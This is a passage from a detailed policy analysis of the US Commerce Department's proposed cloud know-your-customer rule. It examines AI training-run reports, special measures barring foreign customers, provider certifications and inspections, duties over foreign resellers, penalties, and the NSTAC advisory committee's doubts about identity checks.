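Section 7.308 treated a university in Canada the same as a company linked to the Chinese army. Industry groups asked Commerce to limit the reports to countries of concern, as Voci had suggested for the identity checks. This would have spared developers in allied countries from disclosing their plans.

It would also have made the provider's identity checks more important. A developer from a listed country could rent chips through a subsidiary elsewhere, and the provider would have to trace the connection. That could involve checking for the warning signs Egan and Heim list, which include the location of owners, the affiliations of managers, the source of a company's money and the destination of its data.

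Feldgoise and Dohmen were more concerned about how allies would react. They expected that allied governments would object if their companies' AI plans were reported to the US government, and that foreign developers would move to providers in other countries. They advised Commerce to go ahead with the identity checks but delay the AI reports until it had persuaded allies to adopt similar rules. BSA imagined developers reporting to their own governments, which would then share the information.

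A common system would be better than an American one, but it could have taken years. Commerce could have begun with a high threshold that affected only a handful of customers. Feldgoise and Dohmen do not explain in their comment why even that limited duty would have had to wait.

### Was training the right thing to watch?

Feldgoise and Dohmen also asked why Commerce wanted to monitor the training of models rather than their use. A criminal does not need to train a model when free ones are available, and Feldgoise and Dohmen cited a report that cybercriminals had already used Llama 2, which Meta lets anyone download. A developer may not know what its model can do until it has tested the finished model or someone has caused harm with it.

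Commerce did not answer this in the proposal. One reason to watch training is that it involves the fewest customers. Few developers can afford the largest runs, while any number of people may use the resulting model. This reason supports reports on the most advanced models, but not a definition that covers most large models when similar ones are already available to download.

The case also depends on the threshold picking out the most advanced models, which a fixed number may not do for long. Feldgoise and Dohmen noted that developers have strong incentives to reduce the computation needed for training. If a foreign developer trained a leading model on rented American chips with half of 10<sup>26</sup> operations, BSA's threshold would not require a report.

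Egan and Heim warned that better training methods might let developers achieve the same results with less computation, and wanted the government to review the threshold regularly. They also thought a higher threshold could become appropriate if society learned to manage the risks better. Performing 10<sup>25</sup> operations would take about 7 million chip-hours, or 29 days on 10,000 chips. A limit at that level would cover models that a limit of 10<sup>26</sup> would miss, but also more customers doing ordinary work.

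A provider's billing records could help Commerce estimate how much computation a customer used, but not how capable the resulting model is. Commerce would need to know both to decide where the threshold should be.

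## Who could bar a foreign customer or a whole country?

Section 7.307 would have let the Secretary of Commerce cut off a foreign customer's access to computing power through orders called special measures. A report on a training run could not by itself cut off access. One order could bar a foreign person, or people throughout a foreign country, from every American provider at once. The proposal reserved this risk judgment for government more clearly than any other. A provider could supply evidence, but the Secretary would decide and every provider would have to comply.

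### Two kinds of order

Trump (2021), in *Executive Order 13984*, created both measures, and Commerce copied most of his wording.

The Secretary of Commerce could prohibit any account that "involves" a foreign person with a pattern of renting American servers for attacks, or of reselling them to people who carry out attacks. The Secretary could also prohibit accounts held by any foreign person located in a particular "foreign jurisdiction." In either case, the Secretary could impose conditions instead of a ban. Commerce gave no examples of conditions, but they might include stricter identity checks or a cap on the number of servers.

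A jurisdiction can be a country, a region or a smaller territory, even one with an unrecognised government, so Commerce could confine an order to a single province. An order would apply to foreigners based on where they are, not their nationality. If Commerce barred the home country of Norvane, the invented company from earlier examples, a Canadian engineer posted there would lose access to American servers, but an American citizen living there would keep it, because US citizens are US persons wherever they live.

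The wording of the country measure has a gap. The Secretary could make a finding against a country because many people there resell servers to attackers or because many rent servers directly for attacks. But the ban itself covers only countries with a significant number of people "offering" such servers. Read literally, the rule would let the Secretary make a finding against a country where many attackers rent directly from American companies, but not impose the country ban. Trump's order contains the same gap.

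The order limited the person measure to accounts opened or maintained "in the United States", and the preamble repeats that limit, but § 7.307 leaves it out. Since large American providers also run data centres abroad, the omission could extend a ban to servers in Frankfurt or Singapore. That might be sensible, because attackers can use servers abroad too, but it would go further than the order.

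### From suspicion to a ban

The procedure has five steps:

1. The Secretary opens an evaluation on their own initiative, or after a referral from another government agency or a provider.
2. The Secretary considers a list of factors and consults six officials: the Secretaries of State, the Treasury, Defense and Homeland Security, the Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence.
3. The Secretary issues an unclassified written determination that summarises the evaluation and explains how the measure fits the executive order.
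4. Within ten days, the Secretary notifies one committee in each house of Congress.
5. The measure lapses after 365 days unless the Secretary publishes a notice finding that it is still necessary.

The Secretary must consult the six officials but does not need their agreement. Congress receives a notice but has no vote. Section 7.307 does not limit how often or for how long the Secretary can extend a measure.

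The unclassified determination is a useful safeguard, since customers and providers could at least read why Commerce had acted. They might not learn much from it, because it only has to summarise the evaluation, and evidence about foreign attackers is often secret. The section gives the target no hearing, no access to the evidence and no procedure for asking Commerce to lift the ban. A provider facing a civil penalty under § 7.309 would be better protected, because it would get a written explanation and 30 days to argue against the penalty.

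Another section, § 7.305, makes the purpose of the special measures less clear. If Commerce found a provider's identification program inadequate, it could notify the provider of the shortcomings or of "any required special measures". But Commerce could not impose a special measure under § 7.307 just because an American provider's program was inadequate, since that section requires evidence about foreigners. Commerce may have meant only that it could remind a provider, after an inspection, of measures already in force.

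### What were reasonable grounds?

The Secretary needed "reasonable grounds" to conclude that a target met the test. Commerce did not define the phrase. On an ordinary reading, it means enough evidence for a sensible official to reach that conclusion, which is less than a criminal conviction requires.

Section 7.307 describes the conclusion in two ways. According to its opening paragraph, the jurisdiction or person must be "conducting" malicious activity with American servers. For a country, this suggests that its government would have to be behind the attacks. A later paragraph, which follows the order, requires only that the country have "any significant number" of foreign persons who resell servers that attackers use, or who obtain servers for attacks. This test is much easier to meet. The attackers need not be citizens of the country, and its government need not know about them.

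Neither text specifies whether "significant" refers to a number or a share. Suppose one country has 10,000 customers of American providers, 50 of them attackers, and another has 100 customers, 40 of them attackers. The first country has more attackers, but a ban there would exclude 199 honest customers for every attacker, compared with 1.5 in the second. Counting attackers would put countries with large hosting industries at the greatest risk of a ban, although they also have the most legitimate users.

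The Secretary had to consider three factors for a country:

- evidence that attackers had obtained American services from sellers there, including foreign resellers;
- the extent to which the country was a source of malicious cyber activity;
- whether it had a mutual legal assistance treaty with the United States, under which governments help each other gather evidence, and how well American officials had fared in getting information from it.

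The third factor helps distinguish a country that hosts attackers unwillingly from one that shelters them. It also holds residents responsible for their government's conduct, which they may be unable to change.

Before acting against a person, the Secretary had to consider how far that person used American services for attacks, and how far others did so through services the person sold. The Secretary also had to consider two factors that favour restraint, which were whether the services had legitimate business uses and whether milder action would be enough. Both are worded for people who *offer* services, so they could help a foreign reseller with a few bad customers but apparently not a company like Norvane, which rents servers only for itself.

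Harm to honest users in a barred country becomes a factor later, when the Secretary chooses a measure. The Secretary must then consider the effect on legitimate business and whether the measure would put American providers at a significant competitive disadvantage. Other factors include national security, foreign policy and criminal investigations. Commerce added supply chains and public health and safety to the order's list. The text doesn't assign weights to these factors, so a Secretary could acknowledge serious harm to legitimate users and still impose the ban.

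### When would a ban begin?

The proposal gives three incompatible answers. Suppose Commerce issues and publishes a determination against Norvane on 1 March, more than 180 days after the final rule.

| Text | When the measure would start |
|---|---|
| § 7.307(a)(4) | 1 March, as soon as the Secretary issues the determination |
| Preamble | 31 March, 30 days after publication |
| § 7.307(a)(6) | 28 August, because providers have no duty to act for 180 days |
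| Trump's order | 1 March, because the 180 days run from the final rule |

The last row probably explains the mistake. Trump gave the industry a single 180-day grace period, which would start when Commerce issued its final regulations. Commerce instead counted the 180 days from "the issuance of determinations", which would give every ban its own grace period.

The two paragraphs of the legal text are consistent if the measure formally exists from 1 March but providers need not enforce it until August. Only the companies that run the accounts can enforce a ban on them, so Norvane could then lawfully keep its servers for almost six months. A provider that waited until August would have a good defence, because under the explicit terms of paragraph (a)(6) nobody can require it to act sooner.

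That delay would defeat much of the measure's purpose. Commerce justified the rule partly by how quickly attackers move from one server to another, yet the delay would give them half a year's notice. It would also shorten the measure, because the 365 days run from the determination. Without an extension, providers would have to enforce it for only 185 days.

A waiting period makes more sense for a country than for a named person. A hospital or a shop that runs on American servers would need time to move its data, and providers would need time to find the affected accounts. Commerce could have set a short period for named persons and a longer one for residents of a country.

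### A model from money-laundering law

The Bureau of Industry and Security wrote that it had consulted several sources for the special measures, but it named only the sanctions procedures of the Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC). The design comes more directly from section 311 of the USA PATRIOT Act, the 2001 law that is also the basis for the bank identification rule. Under section 311, the Treasury can label a foreign bank or a whole country a "primary money laundering concern" and make American banks take precautions against it. The law firm Steptoe called the measures in Trump's order "roughly analogous" to section 311.

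The wording confirms the connection. Section 311, now § 5318A of Title 31 of the United States Code, also uses the term "special measures" and the "reasonable grounds" test. It contains nearly the same factor on legal assistance treaties and the same ten-day deadline for notifying Congress. One of Commerce's headings also has leftover phrasing from the older law. It refers to persons "of primary malicious cyber-enabled activity concern", a category that appears nowhere else in § 7.307.

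The copy lacks several of the original's limits.

| Subject | Section 311 | § 7.307 |
|---|---|---|
| Range of measures | Five, from keeping records to banning accounts | Two, each a ban or conditions |
| Form of the most severe measure | Regulation only | Written determination |
| Time limit | 120 days for an order, unless a regulation follows | 365 days, extendable by notice |
| What other countries are doing | Treasury must consider it | Not on the list |
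| Size of the problem in a country | Treasury considers the volume of transactions relative to the economy | No equivalent |

The first difference is partly one of wording, since Commerce could require records or extra identity checks under its power to set conditions. But section 311 gives officials a list of these milder alternatives to a ban.

The second and more serious difference is that the Treasury can impose the most severe measure under section 311 only by regulation, which normally gives the public a chance to comment, while Commerce could have barred a country's residents from American servers without consulting anyone outside government. The Treasury's measure closes or restricts "correspondent accounts", which foreign banks hold at American banks to move money through the United States. These resemble the accounts that foreign resellers hold with cloud providers, because in both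 cases the American company may not know who ultimately uses the account.

Such a finding can harm a bank well before any ban is final, as it did Banco Delta Asia, a small bank in Macau. In September 2005 the Treasury named it a primary money laundering concern over its North Korean business and proposed to bar it from correspondent accounts. Depositors rushed to withdraw their money, and Macau's authorities took control of the bank and froze about $25 million in North Korean funds. The Treasury did not make the ban final until March 2007.

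In that case the announcement did most of its damage 18 months before the legal prohibition. A finding against Norvane might work the same way, because few providers would want to keep a customer the government had publicly called a repeat attacker, even if they had until August to close the account. Providers would have less reason to hurry after a finding against a country, because most of the customers they lost would be honest and paying.

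The day after Trump signed his order, the law firm Freshfields described it as "anti-cloud laundering", meaning rules much like those on money laundering but aimed at attackers who move between servers. The firm doubted that a president could create such a field of law through the sanctions power in IEEPA. Congress passed section 311, whereas the cloud version rests on an executive order. But Freshfields' doubt applies mainly to the identification duties, which regulate how American companies run their business. An order forbidding dealings with a named foreign attacker is much closer to an ordinary economic sanction.

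### Would customers move to foreign clouds?

Some commenters in 2021 told Commerce that American companies would lose business from even the threat of special measures, because foreign customers might choose providers based elsewhere. Others doubted that the measures would work. A third group wanted Commerce to use existing government powers, such as OFAC's sanctions procedures or Commerce's own authority to block certain technology transactions.

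The third group had a good point about individuals. Since 2015 the Treasury has been able to freeze the property of people behind significant cyberattacks, and American companies generally cannot do business with anyone it lists. A ban on a named attacker would overlap with that power, though Section 7.307 would also allow conditions short of a ban and set a test specifically for misused servers. The country measure would add more to existing powers, but it is harder to justify because it would exclude people whom nobody suspects.

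BSA accepted that special measures might be necessary in rare circumstances. It wanted the Secretary to consider two more factors before imposing one: whether the government had exhausted diplomacy, and whether the measure would lead customers to use more foreign cloud services.

The diplomacy factor suits countries better than persons. The United States can press a government to act against hosting companies on its territory, but there may be nobody to negotiate with over a single criminal. Even for countries, "exhausted" is a hard standard to meet, because a government that tolerates attackers could prolong talks indefinitely, and American officials could hardly prove that nothing remained to discuss. It would be enough to require the Secretary to explain what the United States had tried and why waiting longer was unlikely to help.

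The second factor partly repeats the existing one on competitive disadvantage, but BSA added a security argument. When an attacker rents from an American company, investigators can demand the records through American courts. If the attacker moves to a foreign provider, investigators may have to wait for another government's help. BSA therefore warned that a ban could make malicious activity harder to identify and disrupt.

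The purposes listed in Section 7.300 include helping law enforcement obtain records and preventing foreigners from using American servers for attacks. A successful ban puts these purposes in conflict, because it helps prevent attacks but leaves investigators with fewer records. The loss is probably small when the ban covers a known attacker who leaves false records everywhere. It is larger when the ban covers a country, because investigators would lose access to the records of every customer there, including those they had not yet begun to suspect.

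The US-China Business Council feared that the proposal as a whole would help Huawei and Alibaba, which it described as the largest IaaS providers after the American ones, especially in emerging markets. A country ban would help them more directly than slow sign-up paperwork would, because it would leave honest customers with only non-American providers to choose from. Nobody estimated how many customers would leave, and the number would depend heavily on which country Commerce chose.

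### Carrying out the government's decision

Commerce could decide that Norvane was dangerous, but each provider would still have to recognise the company. If Norvane applied again under a new name and with a different payment card, the determination would not help unless the provider's identity checks uncovered the connection. A provider exempt from those checks might have no verified owners to compare with the name in the determination. The country measure has the same weakness, since an attacker can use a proxy to appear to be in another country.

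Foreign resellers make enforcement even harder. Norvane might rent from a reseller in a third country that holds an account with an American provider. Because the person measure covers any account that "involves" the barred person, it arguably extends to the reseller's account. The provider would then have to rely on the reseller to check its own customers against the ban. Commerce did not explain whether one barred customer would put the reseller's whole account under the ban.

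AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* reproduces Commerce's definition of a "transaction", which includes a clause against evading § 7.307. But § 7.307 prohibits accounts, not transactions, and uses the word "transactions" only in one of its factors. Commerce should have put the evasion clause in the prohibition.

### What could a provider do in the meantime?

Suppose Norvane's servers are again probing thousands of outside machines, and the provider no longer believes Norvane's claim that it is testing security for clients. The provider can limit the traffic or close the account without waiting for Commerce if its contract allows, just as it can close an account after failed identity checks. Section 7.307 does not require it to take either step before the Secretary acts.

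Closing Norvane's account protects only one provider's machines. Norvane can go to a competitor the same day, and a special measure is the only tool in the proposal that would make every American provider refuse it. The right to make referrals therefore has some value, since a provider often sees the misuse first.

Section 7.307 mentions providers as a source of information but does not specify what a provider's referral should contain, where to send it or when the Secretary must answer. Section 7.310 gives an address for reporting violations of the rule, but a customer who attacks someone else's network has not necessarily broken the identification rules. A provider would have to describe on its certification form how it reports malicious activity to the authorities, but that requirement does not set a reporting procedure.

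One company would also have trouble assembling the evidence. The Secretary must find a "pattern of conduct", but a provider may see only one episode before the attacker moves on. Five providers might each see one attack by the same person and each decide it wasn't worth referring. Commerce had invited comments on requiring providers to report red flags. Such reports could reveal the pattern, but they could also overwhelm officials with false alarms. Requiring reports only when a provider closes an account for suspected attacks would produce fewer and more useful reports.

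The Stored Communications Act could restrict what a provider discloses in a referral, as well as in the AI reports. One exception allows disclosures that protect the provider's own rights or property, and it might apply when a customer uses the provider's machines for attacks. A cautious provider could describe the traffic it had seen and leave investigators to obtain Norvane's name and payment details by subpoena.

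Trump had anticipated this reluctance. In his order, he told the Attorney General and the Secretary of Homeland Security to recommend any further liability protections that providers might need before they would share information. Commerce included none in § 7.307. It also gave providers little incentive to share, because one that has already closed an account gains almost nothing from a referral that warns its competitors. Only a provider seeking an exemption would have a direct reason to help, since cooperation with law enforcement counted in its favour.

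Where nobody is in immediate danger, a provider would do better to preserve its logs, restrict outgoing traffic and call the police before it closes a suspect's account. Investigators may want the suspect's server to stay online for a few days so that they can trace the victims, and an abrupt closure alerts the attacker, who may then destroy the evidence. The Secretary has to consider how a special measure would affect criminal investigations, but a provider acting alone cannot know whether an investigation is under way.

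## Who was to check the judgments of providers and foreign resellers?

Except for special measures, companies would make nearly every decision about individual customers. Commerce planned to check American providers itself, mostly through paperwork, and to have each provider check its own foreign resellers. Commerce could exempt a provider with an approved abuse deterrence program from most of this supervision. Other providers would have to certify their customer identification programs every year and submit them on request, and would face penalties for violations.

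### What the certification form covered

Under § 7.304, each provider would file a form certifying that its customer identification program was in operation and met the requirements of § 7.302. It would also describe:

- how it verified foreign customers, learned of new owners and rechecked old information;
- how it detected and reported malicious activity;
- how it detected foreign customers training reportable AI models;
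- its services, its number of employees and customers, and its customer bases abroad;
- its foreign resellers, with a complete list;
- the accounts of foreign customers it had not verified.

For each unverified account, the provider would give the opening date, the planned closing date and its plan for verifying the customer. It would also have to explain how it would stop people who had failed verification from opening new accounts. This would be difficult because the provider does not know who these people are. It could block a payment card or an email address, but a determined applicant would use another.

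The form's item on AI training fits poorly with § 7.308, under which a provider would have had to report only the training runs it knew about and was not explicitly required to look for others. The item would have required the provider to describe the "mechanisms, services, software, systems, or tools" it used to detect training runs. A provider that used none would have had to admit this to the agency that decided which companies to inspect. Many providers would probably have started monitoring, although Commerce never openly required it.

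BSA asked Commerce to drop the questions about customer numbers, services and foreign customer bases. It argued that attacks come from specific malicious actors, not from groups of customers, so the answers would not help stop attacks. It also warned that collecting such broad data would make it harder for the US government to object when other governments did the same.

Commerce could use the total to choose which providers to examine, though BSA is right that it would not identify an attacker. Fifty unverified accounts would be a serious problem for a provider with 200 customers but a minor one for a provider with 200,000. Requiring providers to describe their foreign customer bases is harder to justify, because having many customers abroad does not indicate lax checks. BSA did not object to the list of resellers, which would have given Commerce needed information, since Commerce had been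 unable to estimate how many resellers existed.

### A certificate every year

Each year the provider would update the form and attest that it had reviewed its program, adapted it to new services and threats, and recorded how it resolved every failed verification. The Bureau of Industry and Security wanted annual updates to protect against new threats and make the programs more efficient and secure.

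Commerce was less clear about which numbers it wanted. Under § 7.304(b), a provider would only have to attest that it had "tracked" how often it failed to verify a customer. According to the preamble, it would also have to disclose how often this happened and, according to a separate passage on paperwork, how many accounts it had refused to open. Both figures are hard to interpret without knowing who applied, because a provider that reports no failures may have honest customers or may accept anyone.

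BSA expected the vast majority of annual certificates to contain no significant new information. Commerce would have to hire people to read them, and the certificates would not prevent attacks. BSA wanted providers to report only significant changes to their programs, which § 7.304(c) already required them to report between certificates.

Section 7.309(b) also supports BSA's case, because a provider's statement to Commerce remains in effect until the provider corrects it. A provider that certified a sound program in January and abandoned it in March could be liable for a false statement well before its next certificate was due. But if providers report only changes, Commerce cannot tell whether a provider that files no report has kept its program unchanged or stopped checking. A yearly one-page confirmation with the number of unverified accounts would still have made someone look, with much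 less paperwork.

Commerce estimated that the annual review and certificate would take each provider between eight and 24 hours. For its own work, it assumed that two officials would each spend an average of ten hours on each of 500 notifications, a total of 10,000 hours, or nearly five full-time jobs. But its total cost estimate would pay for only 4,000 hours, or about two jobs. The i2Coalition thought two employees would be far too few. It pointed to an industry category with more than 17,000 firms as the best match for Commerce's definition of IaaS.

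### Inspections and assessments

Commerce could also ask for the written program of a provider or any of its foreign resellers, and the provider would have ten calendar days to produce it. If Commerce found shortcomings, the provider would have to fix them and resubmit the program for another review.

Under § 7.305, Commerce could assess a provider's compliance. Commerce would have "sole discretion" to evaluate the provider's risk and could draw on certification forms, public sources and any other information it obtained. The criteria included whether attackers were likely to use the provider's services, whether a foreign customer was likely to train a reportable model on them, and whether the provider had missed a certification or failed to carry out earlier recommendations.

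An agency with few inspectors needs freedom to choose whom to inspect, but some of these criteria have little to do with how well a provider does its job. Any company that rents out large clusters of AI chips is a likely place to train a reportable model, however good its checks are. Section 7.305 also does not require Commerce to tell providers why it rated them as risky.

The provider and Commerce might also assess the same risk differently. A provider could design light checks for its smallest servers because it has seen little abuse of them, while Commerce might know from intelligence reports that attackers prefer those servers. The provider could not have known this when it designed its program, but Section 7.305 does not require Commerce to consider what the provider could have known.

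After an assessment, Commerce could request an audit, recommend improvements and later check on them. It could also review a transaction, or a class of transactions, under subpart B of the same regulations, which contains its procedures for blocking or restricting certain technology deals. Those procedures were designed mainly for products supplied by companies linked to foreign adversaries, and Commerce did not explain how they would apply when the supplier was American and the customer foreign.

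Providers were not entirely free to ignore Commerce's recommendations. A provider that did not carry them out would count as a greater risk, and § 7.309 separately prohibits failing to comply with Commerce's "notices or orders". Commerce also listed special measures, which are binding, among the things it might recommend.

Section 7.305 does not specify who would carry out an audit or what evidence the auditor would accept. CDT's submission and CCIA's *Comments of the Computer & Communications Industry Association* both warn that providers would keep Americans' data as a precaution, and the uncertainty about audits makes that warning more plausible.

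In the preamble, Commerce asked whether it should "receive and approve all CIPs" (customer identification programs). Providers would then have known that their programs were adequate before relying on them, but Commerce would have had the final judgment on every program and needed a much larger staff. Commerce seems to have already assumed some form of approval, because one passage lists failing to "seek reauthorization" of a program each year as a violation. However, the legal text does not provide for any authorization that could be renewed.

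### Making providers supervise resellers

To carry out Biden's AI order, § 7.303 would require each provider to ensure that every foreign reseller "maintains and implements" a written identification program. The provider would also have to collect each reseller's information for the certification form and send it to Commerce every year.

Commerce estimated that a manager would need about three weeks to teach a provider's resellers about the rule and help them set up programs. It then allowed the manager between one day and one week a year to process resellers' reports and reports on AI training. Even a week, though enough to collect forms, is hardly enough to check whether several foreign companies follow their written procedures.

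The proposed rule is inconsistent about whether resellers must recheck their customers periodically. Section 7.303(b) includes rechecking in a reseller's program, but § 7.303(e) and § 7.302(c) leave it out. Commerce also defined a foreign reseller in two ways. In the preamble, the reseller must have an account with an American provider. The definition in § 7.301 omits this condition, so it could include a company that buys from another foreign reseller, and the American provider might then be responsible for a business it didn't know about.

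Under § 7.301, a reseller is someone who obtains IaaS products and then offers "those products" to others. The i2Coalition was therefore mistaken when it complained that Commerce had not defined "reseller" and that the term might cover any website that lets users upload a document. A company that rents servers to run its own recruitment website does not resell the servers.

A company that adds its own tools to a rented server and sells the combination is harder to classify. The i2Coalition wanted the definition to cover only products that a company resells unchanged and with the provider's express authorisation. The authorisation condition would have left a gap, since attackers could look for resellers that had never asked permission. Commerce's broader wording applied to any provider that contracts with foreign resellers or "otherwise" allows them to sell its products.

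Resellers also have commercial reasons to resist supervision. The i2Coalition pointed out that they guard their customer lists closely, and that giving the lists to a supplier could lose them business, for example if the supplier approached the customers directly. This objection is overstated for the identity checks, because a reseller would hand over its program and some statistics but not a list of names. It is much stronger for the AI reports, because a reseller would have to give the provider the name, contact details and payment information of every customer training a reportable model, and these would probably be its largest customers. Commerce could have let resellers send the details directly to the government and give the provider only a receipt.

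CCIA warned that resellers would have to collect identifying information even from customers who used servers outside the United States, and that some foreign governments might be able to demand it. This could endanger a dissident who had chosen a reseller that kept few records. The risk follows directly from the rule's purpose, since local police can also use the records that help American investigators.

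### Judging a reseller's good faith

A provider would have to act if it received evidence that a reseller had no working identification program or was not making "good-faith efforts" to prevent malicious use. Commerce did not define "good-faith efforts."

Suppose Norvane, the invented company from earlier examples, rents its ten servers from Oriel, a foreign reseller with 2,000 customers and one large account with an American provider. A victim complains to the provider that servers in Oriel's account are probing its network. The provider forwards the complaint to Oriel, which shuts down Norvane's servers that afternoon.

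Oriel's quick response is good evidence of good faith, so the provider should be able to keep it as a reseller. But § 7.303(e) also requires a provider to end the relationship if continuing it "otherwise increases the risk" of malicious use. Every reseller increases that risk compared with having none. Commerce must have meant something narrower, perhaps only resellers much riskier than others, but it gave no standard for comparison.

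BSA objected that providers cannot see into a reseller's business and so cannot judge its good faith or monitor its efforts. It asked Commerce to remove the duty to close an account on this ground. The objection is strong against the duty to ensure that resellers *implement* their programs, because a provider can read Oriel's written program but cannot watch its staff apply it. It is weaker against the good-faith test, which applies only once a provider has received evidence. If Oriel had ignored twenty complaints about Norvane, the provider would know without seeing inside the company. Commerce could have replaced "good faith" with a test that providers can apply from outside, such as a deadline for answering abuse complaints.

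The focus on evidence also gives providers a reason not to ask questions. Voci warned that legal and reputational worries may already discourage small companies from looking for malicious activity on their services. Under § 7.303, a provider that never asked how Oriel checked its customers would receive less of the evidence that would require it to act. Commerce's definition of "knowledge" covers deliberate ignorance, but the first duty to act depends on receiving evidence, not on knowledge.

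### Termination or suspension?

Commerce set out two procedures for dealing with resellers that broke the rules, one for identity checks and one for AI reports. It described a stricter version of the identity-check procedure in the preamble.

| Step | Identity checks, § 7.303(e) | Identity checks, preamble | AI reports, § 7.308(f) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First response | "Take steps" to close the account and report any malicious activity | Report malicious activity and close the accounts involved | Notify the reseller and ask for written proof that it complies or has fixed the problem |
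| Final response | End the relationship within 30 days if the reseller has not fixed the problem | End the relationship within 30 days, with no mention of a chance to fix the problem | Suspend service if the problem continues, with no deadline |
| Return of service | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | After "adequate assurances" from the reseller |

Under the preamble's version, evidence of malicious activity by Norvane could be enough to make the provider drop Oriel, and 1,999 other customers might lose their servers. SIIA also understood the rule to require termination within 30 days if a reseller did not comply. Section 7.303 is more lenient because it gives the reseller a chance to fix the problem. But it is unclear whether the 30 days run from the first evidence or from the moment the provider learns that the problem remains. Oddly, the provider must begin closing the account before it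 knows whether the reseller will comply.

The procedure for AI reports is fairer because it requires the provider to hear from the reseller first, and because a suspension does less lasting damage than termination. But it sets no deadline, so a reseller could spend weeks arguing over whether it should have reported a training run, and by then the run might be over. Commerce could have used the same procedure for both duties, with notice to the reseller, a 30-day limit and a suspension that ended when the reseller complied. It did not explain why it chose two different procedures.

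Either procedure would require changes to existing contracts. SIIA expected that the AI reports would require providers to renegotiate their agreements with customers and resellers, temporarily disrupting business. The identity rules would raise the same difficulty, and Commerce asked about the contractual problems of ending a relationship with a reseller. The department expected to give providers up to a year to bring resellers into compliance. That seems long enough to add a termination clause to most contracts, though a reseller with a long fixed term might refuse.

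### The penalties

Commerce wanted the new cloud rules to have their own enforcement section. Section 7.309 prohibits, among other things, failing to maintain an identification program, missing a report or certification, and making false statements to Commerce.

The maximum civil penalty is $250,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater, so the second figure applies to any transaction above $125,000, before adjustment for inflation. For a small server, the maximum would be $250,000, however little the customer paid. A provider that failed to report a $69 million training run, like the one in the earlier example, could be fined up to $138 million.

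The provider would have 30 days to argue against a fine, and the Secretary would then have another 30 days to make a final decision. The department that had found the violation would thus also judge the provider's defence, although the government could go to a federal court to collect the fine.

A provider could apparently be fined for an honest mistake. In the preamble, Commerce wrote that unintentional violations were "more likely to result in civil penalties" than criminal ones. Section 7.309 also prohibits "continuing to transact" with a foreign reseller that has no working identification program, with no stated requirement that the provider know this. The same sentence refers to § 7.303, so Commerce may have meant to punish only providers that had evidence and ignored it, but it did not say so.

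The criminal penalties apply to anyone who "willfully" violates the rule. In the preamble, Commerce used a looser standard, writing that "intentionally or knowingly" breaking the rules could be a crime. A wilful violation usually requires some awareness that the conduct is unlawful, and an employee may know which checks the company has skipped without realising that the law requires them.

BSA called the criminal penalties disproportionate and asked Commerce to remove them. It argued that they would discourage legitimate business and make foreign providers more attractive, and that civil fines were more than sufficient. The concern is understandable because the proposed rule left so many standards undefined. But removing the paragraph from § 7.309 would have achieved little, because IEEPA itself makes wilful violations of regulations issued under it a crime. It would have been more useful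 for Commerce to state that a reasonable, honestly recorded risk judgment would not count as a wilful violation, even if Commerce later disagreed with it. Commerce could then have reserved criminal cases for companies that invented records or had a written program but did not follow it.

### What discretion was worth to a provider

A provider could choose its own checks, but Commerce could later decide that the choice had been wrong. Such a risk makes lenient checks less attractive, even when they are reasonable. Suppose a provider opens 1,000 foreign accounts a year and can either examine documents at $12 per customer or use a lighter check at $2. The lighter check saves $10,000 a year, but a 4 percent chance of a $250,000 fine would, on average, cancel that saving.

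The fine might also be much larger, because Section 7.309 does not specify whether an inadequate program is one violation or a separate violation for every account. If each account counts separately, the maximum for 1,000 accounts is $250 million. Commerce would be very unlikely to seek that much, but a small company's lawyer could not rule it out.

Allowing providers to fix shortcomings under § 7.305(a) reduces this danger but does not remove it. A provider can satisfy the inspectors by correcting its program on time, but nothing in § 7.309 protects it from a fine for accounts it opened before the inspection. Commerce could have promised not to penalise a provider for earlier accounts if the provider had followed a documented risk assessment and corrected its program when told to. Providers could then have used the freedom that the risk-based standard was supposed to give them.

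Commerce also gave providers little reason to report their own mistakes. Under § 7.310, anyone who learned of a possible violation could notify Commerce's technology office, but the department specified that such a report was not a "voluntary self-disclosure" under the export control rules, which usually lowers a company's penalty for an export violation. The cloud proposal offered no similar leniency, so a provider that discovered a weakness in its checks would have risked a fine by admitting it. Leniency for providers that reported and fixed their own failures would probably have brought Commerce more useful information than the annual certificates.

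## Would the identity checks have stopped attackers, and at what cost?

Many opponents of the proposal argued that identity checks would be expensive, put honest people's data at risk and fail to stop attackers. To support the last point, they often cited a report that a presidential advisory committee approved in September 2023, four months before Commerce published its proposal.

### The advisory committee's report

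The President's National Security Telecommunications Advisory Committee (NSTAC) is a group of company executives who advise the White House on communications security. In December 2022 the White House asked it to study how foreign attackers abuse American infrastructure and what companies were doing about it voluntarily. A subcommittee heard from cloud companies, bankers, researchers and government officials, including some from the FBI and the Bureau of Industry and Security.

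NSTAC found in *Addressing the Abuse of Domestic Infrastructure by Foreign Malicious Actors* (2023) that making providers verify foreign customers "would be unlikely to decrease" this abuse. The committee also warned of friction with allies whose help the United States needs against attackers.

Companies that would have had to run the checks played a large part in writing the report. Stephen Schmidt of Amazon and Hock Tan of Broadcom, a chip and software maker, led the subcommittee, whose members included employees of Google, Microsoft and Oracle. According to the minutes, NSTAC's *Member Conference Call* (2023), Scott Charney of Microsoft chaired the meeting where the full committee unanimously approved the report.

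These people know a lot about cloud abuse and may be right, but their interest in the outcome matters more than usual because the finding rests on opinion, not measurement. The committee acknowledged that nobody had shown it a rigorous study of ways to tell foreign abusers from domestic ones, and that it could find no data for comparing cloud companies with banks. One government briefer had no data on whether identity checks would be useful. The committee expected the industry's own best practices to reduce abuse, but admitted that the lack of data made it hard to estimate the value of any solution.

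At the meeting, Tan stated the finding more softly, saying that identity requirements "alone" were not likely to reduce abuse. That version fits better with the committee's account of how companies prevent fraud. Some providers already ask new customers for a name, address and telephone number, and may refuse an account if the address and the internet connection appear to be in different places. Providers can use these details to spot suspicious applicants without proving who they are.

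The committee was also judging Trump's 2021 order, not Commerce's later text. The order called for national identification numbers, which Commerce dropped. Briefers complained that the order did not clearly cover foreign resellers' customers, and Commerce later tried to include them. But these changes did not resolve the central objection that capable attackers would get around the checks.

The 2024 comments add less independent support for the finding than you would expect from their number. The US-China Business Council repeated another of the committee's findings almost word for word without naming the committee. Steve Kelly, who signed the Institute for Security and Technology's comment, had briefed the subcommittee as a National Security Council official.

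### How an attacker could get past the checks

According to NSTAC, attackers get servers by signing up as ordinary customers, using stolen identities or payment cards, or breaking into other people's accounts. Commenters described other routes. The table shows what an identity check could do about each.

| How the attacker gets a server | Would a check at sign-up stop it? | What the records could give investigators |
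|---|---|---|
| Signs up under a real name or through a real front company | No | The person or company |
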